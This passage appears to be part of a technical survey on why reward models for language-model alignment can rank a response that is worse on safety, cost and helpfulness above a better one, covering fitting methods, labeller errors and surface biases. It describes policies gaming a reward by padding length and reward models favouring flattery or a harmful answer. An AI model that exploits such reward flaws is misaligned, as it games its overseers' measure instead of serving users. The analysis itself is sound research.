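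For dominance, richer features should help more than they hurt. A reward model that cannot distinguish the plunger from the gel can at best give them equal scores, and the cycle that reduces agreement in the example contains no dominated pair. Learning the features from the same comparisons is less certain to help. Dong and colleagues argue that training the features and the reward together is not guaranteed to reduce either part of the loss from one round to the next. Their results also concern the total loss, not how the model orders dominated pairs.

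### Evening out the comparisons

The developer can also change the data. A comparison between a and b affects a linear fit only through the difference between their feature vectors. The direction of this difference determines which voters prefer a, and its length determines how strongly the pair affects the weights. In the four-option example, the difference was long for the pairs voters disagreed about and very short for the pair they agreed on.

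Hollender and Kraiczy consider the opposite extreme, in which the data contain every direction equally often and every difference has length 1. They prove that the best-fitting linear reward then respects every unanimous preference, even on pairs nobody compared. The theorem requires at least two voters whose weights point in different directions and covers the Bradley–Terry loss and many other convex losses.

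The proof relies on the data being distributed the same way in every direction. A voter's loss then depends only on the length of the fitted weight vector and its angle to the voter's own weights, and a smaller angle means a lower loss. Suppose the fitted weights reverse some direction x that every voter prefers. Turning the weight vector toward x by a suitable amount, without changing its length, reduces its angle to every voter's weights. This lowers every voter's loss, so the original weights were not the best fit.

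For the Bradley–Terry loss, one can also calculate where the weights end up. Let q(x) be the share of votes for direction x. At the minimum,

average over all directions x of x · [σ(θ·x) − q(x)] = 0.

By symmetry, the average of x · σ(θ·x) points along θ. The average of x · q(x) points along the sum of the voters' unit weight vectors, each multiplied by that voter's share of the votes, so the fitted weights do too. With two thirds of the votes on helpfulness and one third on safety, the weights are positive and in the ratio 2 to 1. The same votes on the four options gave weights of −1 and −1.

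The formula also shows why the fitted reward can disagree with the majority. In this case the majority always prefers the more helpful response, so a reward that agreed with the majority on every pair would have to ignore safety completely, and the fitted reward does not. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that majority consistency can fail in this way for a wide class of losses, but they doubt that it is desirable here. Majority consistency would give helpfulness all the influence at 51% of the votes and none at 49%. The case against it is stronger when the voters are attributes, because any two of three equally weighted attributes would overrule the third whenever they agreed, even if their advantage was tiny and the third attribute's loss was severe.

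The assumption of equal lengths matters, though the lengths may vary at random if their distribution is the same in every direction and for every voter. Hollender and Kraiczy give a two-voter case in which differences are slightly longer in some directions than in others, and the fit again reverses a unanimous preference. The two voters have nearly opposite weights and nearly equal shares, so they agree on only a narrow range of directions. Attributes that conflict on most pairs, as helpfulness and harmlessness sometimes do, come closest to this case.

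A developer can equalise the lengths by dividing each difference by its own length before computing the loss. In the four-option example, this changes the fitted weights from about −1 each to about 3.8 on helpfulness and 1.7 on safety, even though the directions are still very uneven. It also makes the fit more sensitive to noise. The theorem assumes that voters never make mistakes, but people comparing two nearly identical responses often choose almost at random, and normalising gives those choices as much influence as clear ones.

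Evening out the directions is harder, because a developer controls feature differences only through the choice of prompts and responses, and may have no responses that differ in the required direction. Hollender and Kraiczy suggest using principal component analysis to find the directions in which the normalised differences vary most, then reweighting comparisons or collecting more. They do not say how many comparisons would be enough.

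Whether the data are even also depends on the features. If training stretches one feature relative to the others, evenly spread directions become bunched, so a data set that was balanced at the start of training may not stay balanced. The theorem is therefore narrower than Dong and colleagues describe it when they credit Hollender and Kraiczy with a reweighting of the loss that enforces both unanimity and majority consistency.

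### Adding comparisons that favour the right response

A simpler idea is to find dominating responses that score too low and add comparisons that they win. This can backfire because, as the 2025 work on monotonicity shows, a training step on a comparison can lower the winning response's score. The effect on other responses can be worse than the effect on the compared pair.

Take a linear reward with weights of 0.4 on helpfulness and 0.6 on safety, and three constructed responses.

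| Response | Helpfulness | Safety | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 1.5 | 1.30 | 0.925 |
| b | 3 | 1 | 1.80 | 0.15 |
| c | 0.5 | 1.4 | 1.04 | 0.95 |

A labeller who compares a with b on safety correctly chooses a. A gradient step then adds a positive multiple k of the difference between their features, (−2, 0.5), to the weights. With k = 0.3, the weights become −0.2 and 0.75. As intended, a now scores above b. But the step has also lowered a's score and put c above a, although a is safer and more helpful than c. Smaller steps would move the scores in the same direction more gradually, and later comparisons might correct the error.

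For a linear reward, such a step always widens the gap between the winner and the loser, because it adds k times the squared distance between them. Bareilles and colleagues prove a local version of this property for a broad class of preference-learning methods. The winner's own score can still fall, because it changes by k(|x_a|² − x_a·x_b), which is negative when x_a·x_b is greater than |x_a|².

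Some models avoid the reversal. If each response has its own free score, a training step raises the winner's score, lowers the loser's and leaves the others unchanged, but such a model cannot score new responses. A linear model whose feature vectors all have the same length also never lowers the winner's score in a single step, because x_a·x_b cannot exceed |x_a|². *Generalizing while preserving monotonicity in comparison-based preference learning models* identifies conditions on the features under which a family of linear models is monotone and can still score responses that nobody has compared.

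Monotonicity still doesn't guarantee dominance. With features of equal length, a step that raises a's score may raise a third response's score by more, even if a dominates that response.

### Building the requirement into the fit

The most direct remedy is to accept only rewards that order the unanimous pairs correctly. Ge and colleagues do this with a voting rule that they call leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality. The Copeland score of a response is the number of other responses that it beats by a majority. The rule builds a ranking from the top down:

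1. List every pair on which all voters agree, and require the final weights to order all of these pairs correctly.
2. Take the response with the highest Copeland score and check whether any weights that meet this requirement rank it first. If none do, try the response with the next highest score, and so on.
3. Fix the first response that passes in first place. Fill second place in the same way from the remaining responses, keeping first place fixed.
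4. Continue to the bottom of the ranking, then return weights that produce it.

Each check is a linear program, an optimisation problem with a linear objective and linear constraints that computers solve efficiently. Solving it finds weights, if any exist, under which r(a) ≥ r(b) + 1 for every required pair. The margin of 1 is arbitrary because weights that put a ahead by any amount can be scaled up. With m responses, the rule requires solving on the order of m² such programs.

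Ge and colleagues prove that the rule respects unanimity. It also returns the ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair, whenever such a ranking exists and a linear reward can produce it. If a majority of voters rank a response first, the rule ranks it first too. If the rule already ranks a response first, moving that response up in one voter's ranking keeps it first. Instead of each person's complete ranking, the rule needs only the unanimous pairs and the majority's choice on every pair, which a developer could estimate by sampling.

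The guarantee requires each voter's ranking to come from some linear reward. Otherwise, there may be no weights that correctly order every pair on which the voters agree, and the rule then cannot choose even the top item in its ranking.

Respecting unanimity also does not guarantee sensible trade-offs. In the four-option example, the Copeland scores of c3, c2, c0 and c1 are 3, 2, 1 and 0, and the rule ranks them in that order. This ranking respects dominance, but it is the same as ranking by helpfulness alone. Whenever one attribute has more than half of the votes and a linear reward can reproduce its ranking, the rule follows that attribute on every pair.

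### Linear programs with slack

Nasipuri and colleagues drop the assumption about voters' rankings. They give each response c in the data an individual correction ε_c, called slack, so that its score is

r(c) = θ·x_c + ε_c.

With large enough corrections, this score can produce any ranking, so the aim is to use as little correction as possible. Their basic linear program minimises the total size of the corrections, subject to

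θ·(x_a − x_b) + ε_a − ε_b ≥ η

for every pair in which a should score above b. The margin η is a small positive number, and each weight must lie between −1 and 1.

The required pairs include all the unanimous ones and as many of the majority ones as possible. Majority preferences can form cycles, and no score can satisfy a whole cycle. Nasipuri and colleagues therefore sort the responses by how many majority contests each one loses, fewest first, and drop any majority preference that contradicts this order. This never drops a unanimous pair, because if everyone prefers a to b, then b loses to a and to every response that beats a, so a has fewer losses and comes earlier.

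The corrected scores respect unanimity for every response in the data. A new response has no correction, so a developer can deploy only the weights θ, which may reverse some of the pairs that the corrections repaired. A second program therefore adds a penalty to the objective. For each required pair, the penalty is λ times the amount by which θ·(x_a − x_b) falls short of η. A larger λ pushes the weights to order more pairs correctly without corrections, and increases the total correction in the solution.

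This penalty does not guarantee that the deployed weights avoid the reversal. In the program as the proofs define it, majority verdicts alone determine which pairs are required. Ge and colleagues proved that any linear rule based only on such verdicts must sometimes reverse a unanimous preference, so their theorem applies to the deployed weights.

### A test on rankings by groups of five people

Nasipuri and colleagues tested their method on data from the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind project in which language models wrote statements for groups of people deliberating on a topic. For each question, five people ranked four statements. The main test used 500 questions (2,000 statements). Each statement was represented by 768 features from a frozen, pretrained text-embedding model. They scored all the methods on their weights alone, without the corrections.

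The linear Bradley–Terry fit reversed 2.24% of the unanimous pairs, and the program with the extra penalty reversed 0.44%. On non-unanimous majority pairs, the rates were 22.71% and 1.72%. The reported totals imply that about a quarter of the roughly 3,000 pairs were unanimous, so the fit reversed about 17 unanimous pairs and the program about 3.

These figures confirm that a standard fit reverses some unanimous preferences on real rankings, though not many. They are weaker evidence that the constraints prevent the reversal, because Nasipuri and colleagues describe no test on held-out questions, and 768 weights can easily fit the training pairs well. Ranking four statements takes three inequalities, so 500 questions require about 1,500. A standard counting theorem for linear classifiers implies that 768 weights can satisfy 1,500 such inequalities more often than not, even if their directions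 are chosen at random and the features have no special alignment.

The comparison may also have been unfair to the Bradley–Terry fit. Its optimiser stopped after at most 100 iterations, and the limit on the weights restricts the fit more than it restricts the linear programs, because the Bradley–Terry loss rewards wide gaps while the programs needed a margin of only 0.00001.

When Nasipuri and colleagues used principal component analysis to reduce the number of features, the advantage on unanimous pairs mostly disappeared.

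| Statements | Features | Reversed by Bradley–Terry | Reversed by the penalised program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 25 | 14.93% | 13.69% |
| 400 | 100 | 5.70% | 5.91% |
| 2,000 | 150 | 8.34% | 9.26% |
| 2,000 | 250 | 6.29% | 8.04% |
| 2,000 | 500 | 3.34% | 5.07% |
| 2,000 | 768 | 2.24% | 0.44% |

With 150 to 500 features, the Bradley–Terry fit reversed fewer unanimous pairs than the program designed to protect them. The program still made fewer errors in total because it did better on the other majority pairs. A likely reason is that the program penalises a given shortfall equally whether the vote was five to nothing or three to two. In the Bradley–Terry loss, five votes for the same response add up, while three votes against two largely cancel out. When there are too few features to satisfy every pair, the Bradley–Terry fit therefore reverses more of the close pairs and fewer of the unanimous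 ones.

In the table's results for 2,000 statements, both methods reversed a smaller share of unanimous pairs each time the number of features increased. This agrees with the theory that a model reverses fewer pairs as it gains freedom relative to its data, at least among the pairs used to fit it.

In this test, a pair was unanimous if five participants agreed on which statement they preferred. Nobody recorded whether the preferred statement was safer, cheaper or more helpful, so the 2.24% is not a violation rate for dominance across attributes.

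A developer could run the same program with safety, cost and helpfulness as the three voters, but the majority constraints would then require the reward to favor a response that is better on any two attributes, even if it is worse on the third. Keeping only the unanimous constraints and learning the trade-offs with an ordinary Bradley–Terry loss would be enough to protect dominance. Nasipuri and colleagues did not test that combination.

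Even then, the constraints would cover only the listed pairs. In the four-option example, the single unanimous pair differs equally in helpfulness and safety, so the constraint requires only that the two weights have a positive sum. Weights of 2 on helpfulness and −1 on safety satisfy it. With those weights, a new response would still score 1 point lower than another even if it were 0.5 units more helpful and 2 units safer. To prevent this for every pair, the developer has to keep each attribute's weight from going negative, which is possible only if the model scores each attribute separately.

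## When people choose the option that is worse on every attribute

The reversals in the last two sections can occur even if every labeller judges every pair correctly. Real labellers also sometimes choose the dominated response by mistake. If most labellers prefer the gel to the plunger, a reward model that predicts their choices accurately has to score the gel higher. Psychologists have studied such choices for decades, mostly with gambles and consumer goods, and their experiments give a fairly good idea of when to expect them.

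### Lotteries in which the better option is easy or hard to see

In *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (1986), Tversky and Kahneman asked 88 students to choose between two lotteries in which the colour of a marble drawn from a box determined the prize.

| Marble | Share of marbles | Worse lottery | Better lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 90% | $0 | $0 |
| Red | 6% | win $45 | win $45 |
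| Green | 1% | win $30 | win $45 |
| Blue | 1% | lose $15 | lose $10 |
| Yellow | 2% | lose $15 | lose $15 |

The colours here correspond to the attributes of a response. The better lottery dominates because it pays at least as much on every colour and more on green and blue, and all 88 students chose it.

Tversky and Kahneman also gave 124 students the same two lotteries with equal prizes merged. In the better lottery, red and green both won $45, so they became one colour covering 7% of the marbles. In the worse lottery, blue and yellow both lost $15, so they became one colour covering 3%. Each lottery now had four colours, and green won $30 in the worse lottery but lost $10 in the better one. The chance of each prize had not changed, so the better lottery was still worth 20 cents more on average. Yet 58% of the students chose the worse one, even though they knew that one in ten of them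 would play for real money.

In Tversky and Kahneman's explanation, people first look for an option that dominates the other and take it if they see one. Otherwise they compare the options' overall appeal and give small probabilities too much weight, so a 6% chance and a 1% chance listed separately count for more than a single 7% chance. The merged version lists the gains separately in the worse lottery and the losses separately in the better one, so the overweighting favours the worse lottery in both cases.

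People can also miss dominance when they have to combine two choices to see it. In another problem, 150 students made two choices at the same time. One was between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of winning $1,000. The other was between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. The sure gain and the risky loss were chosen together by 73% of the students. This pair gives a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The opposite pair gives the same chances of winning $250 and losing $750, but only 3% of the students chose it. When Tversky and Kahneman showed people the combined gambles, everyone chose the better one. Birnbaum and Navarrete's 1998 experiments on gambles also hid dominance by changing how the outcomes were split up.

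A reward model that matched the 58% exactly would score the worse lottery 0.32 above the better one. The same model could also match the choices of the 88 students, because it can score the two wordings differently. It would then rank the lotteries correctly in one wording and wrongly in the other, while matching people's choices in both.

### Judging options one at a time

People in the lottery experiments saw both options. In *Less Is Better*, Hsee (1998) showed some students only one of two products and asked what they would pay for it, while others priced both.

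| Larger option | Smaller option | Prices when seen alone (larger, smaller) | Prices when seen together (larger, smaller) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 oz of ice cream in a 10 oz cup | 7 oz in a 5 oz cup | $1.66, $2.26 | $1.85, $1.56 |
| Ice cream level with the rim of a tall cup (drawing only) | Less ice cream, heaped above a short cup | $1.80, $2.23 | $2.02, $1.81 |
| Dinnerware with 31 intact pieces and 9 broken | 24 intact pieces | $23.25, $32.69 | $32.03, $29.70 |

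The three studies had 69, 98 and 104 participants. The larger dinnerware set contained everything in the smaller one plus six good cups and a good saucer, yet students who saw only one of the sets offered about $9 less for the larger one. Hsee argues that people judging one thing alone rely on whatever is easy to evaluate. Few people know whether seven ounces is a generous serving, but anyone can see that a cup is overflowing. When people see both servings, they can easily compare the amounts, and the cups matter less. The economist John List made a similar comparison in 2002 with bundles of sports cards.

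Hsee points out that the separate prices do not, strictly speaking, violate dominance, because each student saw only one set of dishes and so nobody knowingly preferred the lesser one. But if a developer trained a reward model on ratings from people who each saw one response, the model would score both options on the same scale. It would then violate dominance by giving the smaller set of dishes the higher score.

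A similar case in text might be an answer introduced as ten tips that contains eight, compared with one introduced as five tips that contains seven of the same eight. When each is read alone, the first looks incomplete and the second generous. The dinnerware example is a poorer guide to text because a buyer can throw away a broken saucer, but a reader may not recognise a bad tip, so an answer with more good advice and also more errors is usually a trade-off.

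### What labellers can see

In these experiments, people followed dominance when they could see it but often violated it when they couldn't. Labellers for reward models normally see both responses together, which usually avoids the problem in Hsee's studies. This should prevent many reversals when the difference is visible, such as a missing step.

A labeller who sees both responses may still miss that one is better on every attribute. The students who chose the worse lottery also saw both options, and everything they needed was on the page in a few short lines. Comparing two answers of several hundred words is harder than comparing the merged lotteries in that the labeller must first work out how safe, cheap and helpful each answer is, and she may lack the facts to do so. If the answer recommending the gel leaves out its price, or that it is caustic and works only on grease, she has to know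 this already or look it up.

Expertise may sometimes help. Tversky and Kahneman thought a sophisticated decision maker could see the dominance that most of their students missed. But in a related study they describe, people's choices between two lung cancer treatments depended on whether they were shown survival or death rates, and the effect was no smaller for experienced physicians. Those treatments involved a real trade-off, so this is only indirect evidence about dominance.

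All of this is inferred from studies of choices about lotteries and ice cream. Direct evidence would require preference data that record both how labellers judged each attribute and which response they chose.

### Ratings and choices in HelpSteer2-Preference

One data set, from *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025), has both attribute ratings and overall preferences. Annotators read a prompt and two responses, and rated each response on a five-point scale for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They then chose the better response, marked it as slightly better, better or much better, and wrote a justification. They could reject both responses as invalid but could not declare a tie. Most pairs have at least three usable judgements.

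Wang and colleagues compare annotators' choices only with their helpfulness ratings, so the results don't show how often annotators chose a response they had rated lower on helpfulness, correctness and coherence. The correlation between preference strength and the difference in helpfulness is 0.90, and 93.4% of strong preferences go with a helpfulness difference of three or four points. Choices that go against a large difference in helpfulness must therefore be uncommon. Smaller differences leave more room for disagreement. When two responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still preferred one overall in 45.5% of cases. The ratings and choices are public and cover the same responses, so anyone could count how often annotators chose the response they had rated lower on all three attributes.

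A low count of such choices would be less reassuring than it seems, because the same people rated the responses and then chose between them. An annotator who overlooks a false claim will probably rate the response as correct and then choose it, so her ratings and choice agree and the count misses the error. The count would find only cases where people contradict their own ratings. Finding dominance that annotators missed requires separate attribute ratings from someone who has checked the facts.

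Complexity and verbosity need different treatment because neither more nor less of either is always better. A biologist may want a more complex account of photosynthesis than a ten-year-old does. Under the ranking guidelines, annotators should penalise unnecessary verbosity and prefer the shorter of two responses that are otherwise tied. Suppose one response scores 4 on helpfulness, correctness and coherence and 2 on verbosity, while another scores 3 on the first three and 4 on verbosity. The first response dominates if less verbosity counts as better, but the pair is a trade-off if more does. It is safest to leave complexity and verbosity out of the test, or to decide how much detail each prompt calls for.

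Verbosity is also a poor substitute for cost. It may roughly track the number of tokens in a response, but not what the user would spend by following the advice. The data are even less useful for studying safety, because they include no safety rating and Wang and colleagues report that they contain no unsafe content.

The guidelines give some protection against hidden errors. Correctness ranks second, after instruction following but ahead of formatting and clarity, and annotators are supposed to search the internet when unsure whether something is correct. But an annotator who finds a false claim plausible may not feel unsure, and so may not search.

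### How a few wrong labels change other rankings

A mistaken label can also affect pairs that nobody compared. Under the Bradley–Terry model all responses to a prompt share one scale, so their positions relative to a third response determine their positions relative to each other. Xu and Kankanhalli (2025), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, analyse how sensitive these indirect predictions are. Write p(i, j) for the predicted chance that people prefer response i to response j, and L(p) = log(p / (1 − p)) for the score gap that corresponds to a probability p. Gaps add up, so for any third response k,

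L(p(i, j)) = L(p(i, k)) + L(p(k, j)).

A tiny change in a probability near 0 or 1 means a large change in the gap. In Xu and Kankanhalli's example, p(i, k) is 0.99 and p(k, j) is 0.02 in the data, which makes p(i, j) about 0.67. If training instead produces 0.9801 for p(i, k), p(i, j) falls to 0.50. If it produces 0.9999, p(i, j) rises to 0.995 by their formula, although they print 0.96.

By the same arithmetic, two mistaken labels can reverse the ranking. Suppose 100 labellers compare the plunger with an answer that says to leave the drain alone, and 100 others compare the gel with that answer. The plunger wins 99 times and the gel 98 times. No one compares the plunger with the gel, but the fit puts the plunger 0.70 ahead. If two more labellers click the wrong button, so that the plunger wins 97 times, the fit puts the gel 0.42 ahead.

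Lopsided votes show which response is better but give a poor estimate of how much better. With 100 labels on each comparison, the standard error of the difference between plunger and gel is about 1.2, which is larger than the difference itself. Obvious dominance produces lopsided votes, so a data set full of easy pairs may reveal little about how to order two good answers that both beat the same bad one. Asking people to compare the plunger and the gel directly would be much more informative.

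Xu and Kankanhalli call a preference "dominant" when its probability is near 0 or 1, whether or not the preferred option is better on every attribute. To test how such preferences affect a model's other preferences, they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on invented preferences among dogs, cats and birds. They used direct preference optimization, which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. In one version, 99% of the examples preferred dogs to cats, the share preferring cats to birds varied from 0 to 100%, and no example compared dogs with birds. Across versions with different orders of the animals, small changes in the data sometimes moved a learned preference from near 0 to near 1. When they replaced the 99% with 50%, the preferences changed more gradually. Some of the large shifts occurred where the theory does not predict them, which Xu and Kankanhalli tentatively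 attribute to the model's existing biases and to difficulties in optimization.

Near-certain predictions are common in at least one real reward model. On 8,552 pairs from an Anthropic data set of human preferences, the model that Wang and colleagues released gave the response people chose a probability of at least 99% in 21% of pairs. An OpenAssistant reward model did so in only 2%. Wang and colleagues' model also gave the chosen response a probability below 5% in 14% of pairs, strongly favoring the response people had rejected. Either the model or the human label could be wrong in those cases.

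Xu and Kankanhalli also found a prompt on which this reward model ranked a harmful answer above a refusal. A user asks which poison would make someone ill without killing them. The model gave the reply "Why do you want to know this?" a 0.95 probability of being preferred to a short answer suggesting poisonous herbs. When Xu and Kankanhalli added a sentence to the reply in which the assistant says it isn't sure it wants to tell the user, the reply's score fell by about 3.3 and the probability fell to 0.44.

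That example is stronger evidence about wording than about labels. Any model that gives each response a single score obeys the formula above, whatever its training data, so the fall does not show that a mislabelled pair caused it. The harmful answer is also not clearly worse on every attribute, since it does more of what the user asked.

Xu and Kankanhalli suggest collecting rankings of three or more responses, and prove that the sensitive region is smaller for these rankings. They also describe a choice between representing near-certain preferences faithfully and weakening them to make other predictions more stable. Weakening them has a drawback when the near-certain preference is for the safe response.

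### Random errors and shared ones

More labels would fix the drain example if the mistakes are random. Suppose every labeller clicks the wrong button with the same probability e, below one half, on every pair. A response that would win a share p of its comparisons without mistakes then wins a share e + (1 − 2e)p. This moves every win rate toward one half but preserves their order. The Borda scores change by the same formula, so with free scores and unlimited data the fitted ranking does not change.

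Majority voting affects shared mistakes differently from independent ones. The table gives the chance that a majority of labellers chooses the dominated option in two cases. In the first, each labeller errs independently 30% of the time. In the second, developers draw labellers from a population in which 58% choose the dominated option, as with the merged lotteries.

| | 5 labellers | 101 labellers |
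|---|---|---|
| Independent errors, 30% each | 16% | less than 0.01% |
| 58% choose the dominated option | 65% | 95% |

Collecting more labels for each comparison averages out random mistakes, but when most people make the same mistake, it makes the majority label almost certain to be wrong. A reward model trained on those labels learns the dominance violation as if it were a preference. Tversky and Kahneman make a similar point about theories of choice, calling such violations "too systematic to be dismissed as random error".

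Even random errors are harmless only if they are about equally common across pairs. Suppose everyone, on careful reading, prefers response a to b and b to c. Response a is hard to read, so labellers misjudge 40% of its comparisons, but only 5% of those between b and c. Response a wins 60% of its comparisons with each of the others, while b wins 40% against a and 95% against c, an average of 67.5%. If each response's score is fitted freely, b ranks above a, although most labels on that pair favour a.

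Some shared biases are easy to cancel. In HelpSteer2-Preference, annotators preferred the second response in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%. Wang and colleagues suggest that annotators may favour what they read last, or that stronger models may have written more of the second responses. If order is the cause, randomising it spreads the advantage evenly over good and bad responses. Randomising order cannot remove a bias toward confident prose or a familiar product, because the response has those features in either position.

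Cleaning the data can strengthen this kind of bias. Wang and colleagues keep the three most similar judgements of each pair, average them, and drop the pair if those three still differ widely. The first two filters raised Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), from 0.489 to 0.843. This is a sensible defence against careless annotators, but it can also remove careful ones. Suppose three of four annotators find a fluent, wrong answer slightly better, while the fourth looks up the claim and marks the correct answer as much better. The procedure would keep the three judgements that favour the wrong answer and discard the fourth, even though only that annotator checked the claim.

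## Surface features that outweigh safety, cost and helpfulness

A reward model can also violate dominance because its score depends on surface features, which are properties of the text, such as length, tone or formatting, other than the attributes under test. Even a model that gives safety, cost and helpfulness sensible positive weights will score the gel above the plunger if the gel answer has enough of a surface feature that the model rewards.

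### When a longer answer outscores a better one

Suppose the score is a weighted sum of the attribute scores plus a term for one surface feature f, with weight v:

r(y) = w_s × safety(y) + w_c × cost(y) + w_h × helpfulness(y) + v × f(y).

If A dominates C, the dominated response C still scores higher whenever

v × (f(C) − f(A)) > w_s × Δs + w_c × Δc + w_h × Δh,

where Δs, Δc and Δh are A's leads on safety, cost and helpfulness. Take a weight of 0.2 on each attribute and a length term of 0.01 per word.

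| | Plunger (A) | Gel (C) |
|---|---|---|
| Safety, cost, helpfulness | 9, 9, 6 | 5, 7, 4 |
| Attribute total | 4.8 | 3.2 |
| Length | 60 words | 240 words |
| Length term | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| Score | 5.4 | 5.6 |

The plunger answer scores 1.6 higher on safety, cost and helpfulness combined, but the gel answer is 180 words longer, which adds 1.8 to its score. The model therefore predicts that 45% of people choose the plunger, compared with 83% if the two answers were equally long.

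The gel needs 160 extra words to tie. A response that trails by only one point on each attribute needs 60, so the length term mostly reverses pairs that are close on the attributes. But unlike the attribute scores, length has no upper limit. With more than 600 extra words, a response that scores zero on all three attributes would outscore one that scores the maximum of ten on each. A policy trained on this reward can therefore raise its score by padding its responses.

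Cost in the table means the price of clearing the drain, but it could also mean the number of tokens in the answer. Suppose it does, and the cost score falls by one point for every 50 words. Fifty extra words then lose 0.2 through the cost attribute and gain 0.5 through the length term, so the model in effect puts a weight of −0.3 on saving tokens. A padded copy of the plunger answer would always score higher than the original, even if it were exactly as safe and helpful.

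Real reward models need not be additive, and length may matter more for an essay than for an arithmetic problem. The comparison still holds for each pair of responses, using the features' effects on that pair.

A reward model can learn from its training data to favor length even if nobody values length. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) cites a 2024 analysis by Singhal and colleagues in which the longer response was preferred in 56–63% of pairs across open data sets. Reward models trained on such data turned this mild imbalance into a strong correlation between length and reward. A plausible reason is that a network can measure length easily but can estimate helpfulness only roughly. If longer answers are more helpful on average, using length improves the network's predictions overall, though it causes errors when the longer answer is worse.

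*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) includes a pair of answers where surface features could outweigh cost and helpfulness. A user asks for the fastest way to become an electrician in the United States. The preferred answer describes an apprenticeship and a licensing exam in a few sentences. The rejected answer is longer, uses numbered lists, and suggests considering a degree in electrical engineering, which is less helpful and would usually cost more. The paper gives no score for the pair, so the example illustrates the risk rather than an observed reversal.

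### Average effects and individual pairs

*SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) measured how strongly a reward model rewards intended and unintended features. It used a public Anthropic data set of 160,800 pairs, collected to make assistants helpful and harmless, and two OpenAssistant reward models with 435 million parameters each. OpenAssistant trained the earlier model on other tasks, such as summarisation, and the later one on those tasks and the Anthropic data.

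GPT-4 Turbo labelled every dialogue for 19 features. Two were "target features", helpfulness and harmlessness, and the other 17 were "spoiler features", such as eloquence and sentiment, which a model might learn to reward by accident. Most labels were yes or no, because GPT-4 Turbo used graded scales inconsistently. Revel and colleagues then fitted the regression

r(t) = α_i + sum over features τ of β_τ × t(τ) + error,

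where t(τ) is 1 if text t has feature τ and 0 otherwise, and α_i is a baseline for the prompt. The coefficient β_τ, which they call the feature imprint, estimates how much higher a text with the feature scores than one without it, when the other labelled features are the same. An appendix to the preprint, *SEAL* (2024), gives the coefficients.

| Feature | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
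| Harmless | −0.85 | 2.09 |
| Helpful | 0.79 | 1.08 |
| Eloquent | 1.40 | 0.81 |
| Sentiment, per step from negative to neutral to positive | 0.59 | 0.77 |
| Coherent | 0.23 | −0.38 |
| Honest | −0.26 | −0.17 |

Training on the Anthropic data clearly taught the later model to reward harmlessness. But the fitted equation adds 1.58 for eloquence and a positive rather than neutral tone combined, and only 1.08 for helpfulness. It therefore scores an eloquent, positive, unhelpful response higher than a plain, neutral, helpful one that is equally harmless. A plain response still scores higher than an eloquent one if it is both more helpful and more harmless, because those two advantages add 3.17, while eloquence and a positive rather than negative tone add only 2.35.

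These figures are averages, but a dominance violation happens on a single pair. If responses better on both targets lead by 3.17 on average, and the lead varies normally across pairs with a standard deviation of 3, the model scores the worse response higher in about 15% of pairs. With the same variation, this happens in 36% of pairs where the responses differ only in helpfulness and the average lead is 1.08. The variation could come from features missing from the regression, such as length or cost, or from an attribute that counts for less on some prompts than on others.

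Revel and colleagues also measured alignment resistance, the share of pairs in which the reward model scores the response the human rejected above the one the human chose. It was 26% for the later model and 43% for the earlier one. The abstract ties the 26% to pairs on which GPT-4 Turbo's choice differed from the human's, but the definition and the results cover the whole data set. On 8% of all pairs, the earlier model's scores matched the human's choice but the later model's did not.

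The 26% does not measure how often the reward models violate dominance. GPT-4 Turbo gave both responses the same labels for helpfulness and harmlessness in 73% of all pairs, so with labels this coarse, most pairs have no dominating response. In other pairs, the person may have chosen the dominated response, and a reward model that respects dominance would then disagree with the person. This may be common, because on the pairs that both reward models ordered against the human choice, GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human only 34% of the time when it had a preference. It agreed 86% of the time on pairs that both ordered as the human did. The 34% could reflect human mistakes, or mistakes that GPT-4 Turbo and the reward models share.

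The published figures allow a rough estimate of something closer to a violation rate. GPT-4 Turbo's labels favoured the more helpful response, or the more harmless one if the two tied on helpfulness. Of the twelve combinations of labels that produce a preference under this rule, ten are cases of dominance and two are trade-offs. If GPT-4 Turbo had a preference equally often whether or not the reward models agreed with the human, the later reward model went against GPT-4 Turbo on about 23% of the pairs where it had a preference. Excluding the trade-offs would give a violation rate for helpfulness and harmlessness, but it would rest on coarse labels from a single language model.

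Revel and colleagues also had another language model reword 1% of the data while keeping its meaning. Agreement with the human choices fell from 74% to 71%. Among texts whose helpfulness and harmlessness labels stayed the same, only sentiment had a clear effect. The odds of a new disagreement rose by 13% when the chosen response became less positive, and by 12% when the rejected one became more positive. Because helpfulness and harmlessness were fixed, this shows sensitivity to tone, not a dominance violation. The results on tone also depend on which model labels the texts. Two smaller language models largely agreed with GPT-4 Turbo about harmlessness, but sometimes not at all about sentiment or eloquence.

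### Changing the style and keeping the content

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) isolated five surface features: length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user, and vagueness. For each feature, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite responses to 100 queries so that the feature became stronger and the rest stayed the same. They scored the resulting pairs with four reward models trained on one public data set, and with three commercial chat models acting as judges. Three people also judged each pair.

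Overall, the reward models favoured the list-formatted version in 89.5% of pairs and the longer version in 60.1%. Averaged over all five features, they disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. For vagueness and jargon, they disagreed more than half the time.

Flattery had less effect on the reward models than on the chat models acting as judges. The reward models favoured the more agreeable version about as often as people, who chose it in about 50% of pairs. The chat models favoured it in roughly 75–85%.

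Bharadwaj and colleagues meant to hold everything else fixed, so most of these results show only that a surface feature changes the score. Length is different if cost includes tokens, because a shorter response then dominates a version that only adds padding. The 60.1% figure would be a rate of dominance violations if the rewriting had added nothing useful. But in their sample pair, the longer text also suggests jogging or cycling for at least 30 minutes a day, which some readers would find helpful.

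The vague rewrites probably make the response worse. In the sample pair, the original explains that exercise reduces visceral fat and so lowers inflammation and diabetes risk, while the vague version says that exercise "helps with weight". If the vague version is less helpful and no safer or cheaper, it is dominated. Nobody scored safety, cost and helpfulness separately, so the vagueness result suggests dominance violations but doesn't show how often they occur.

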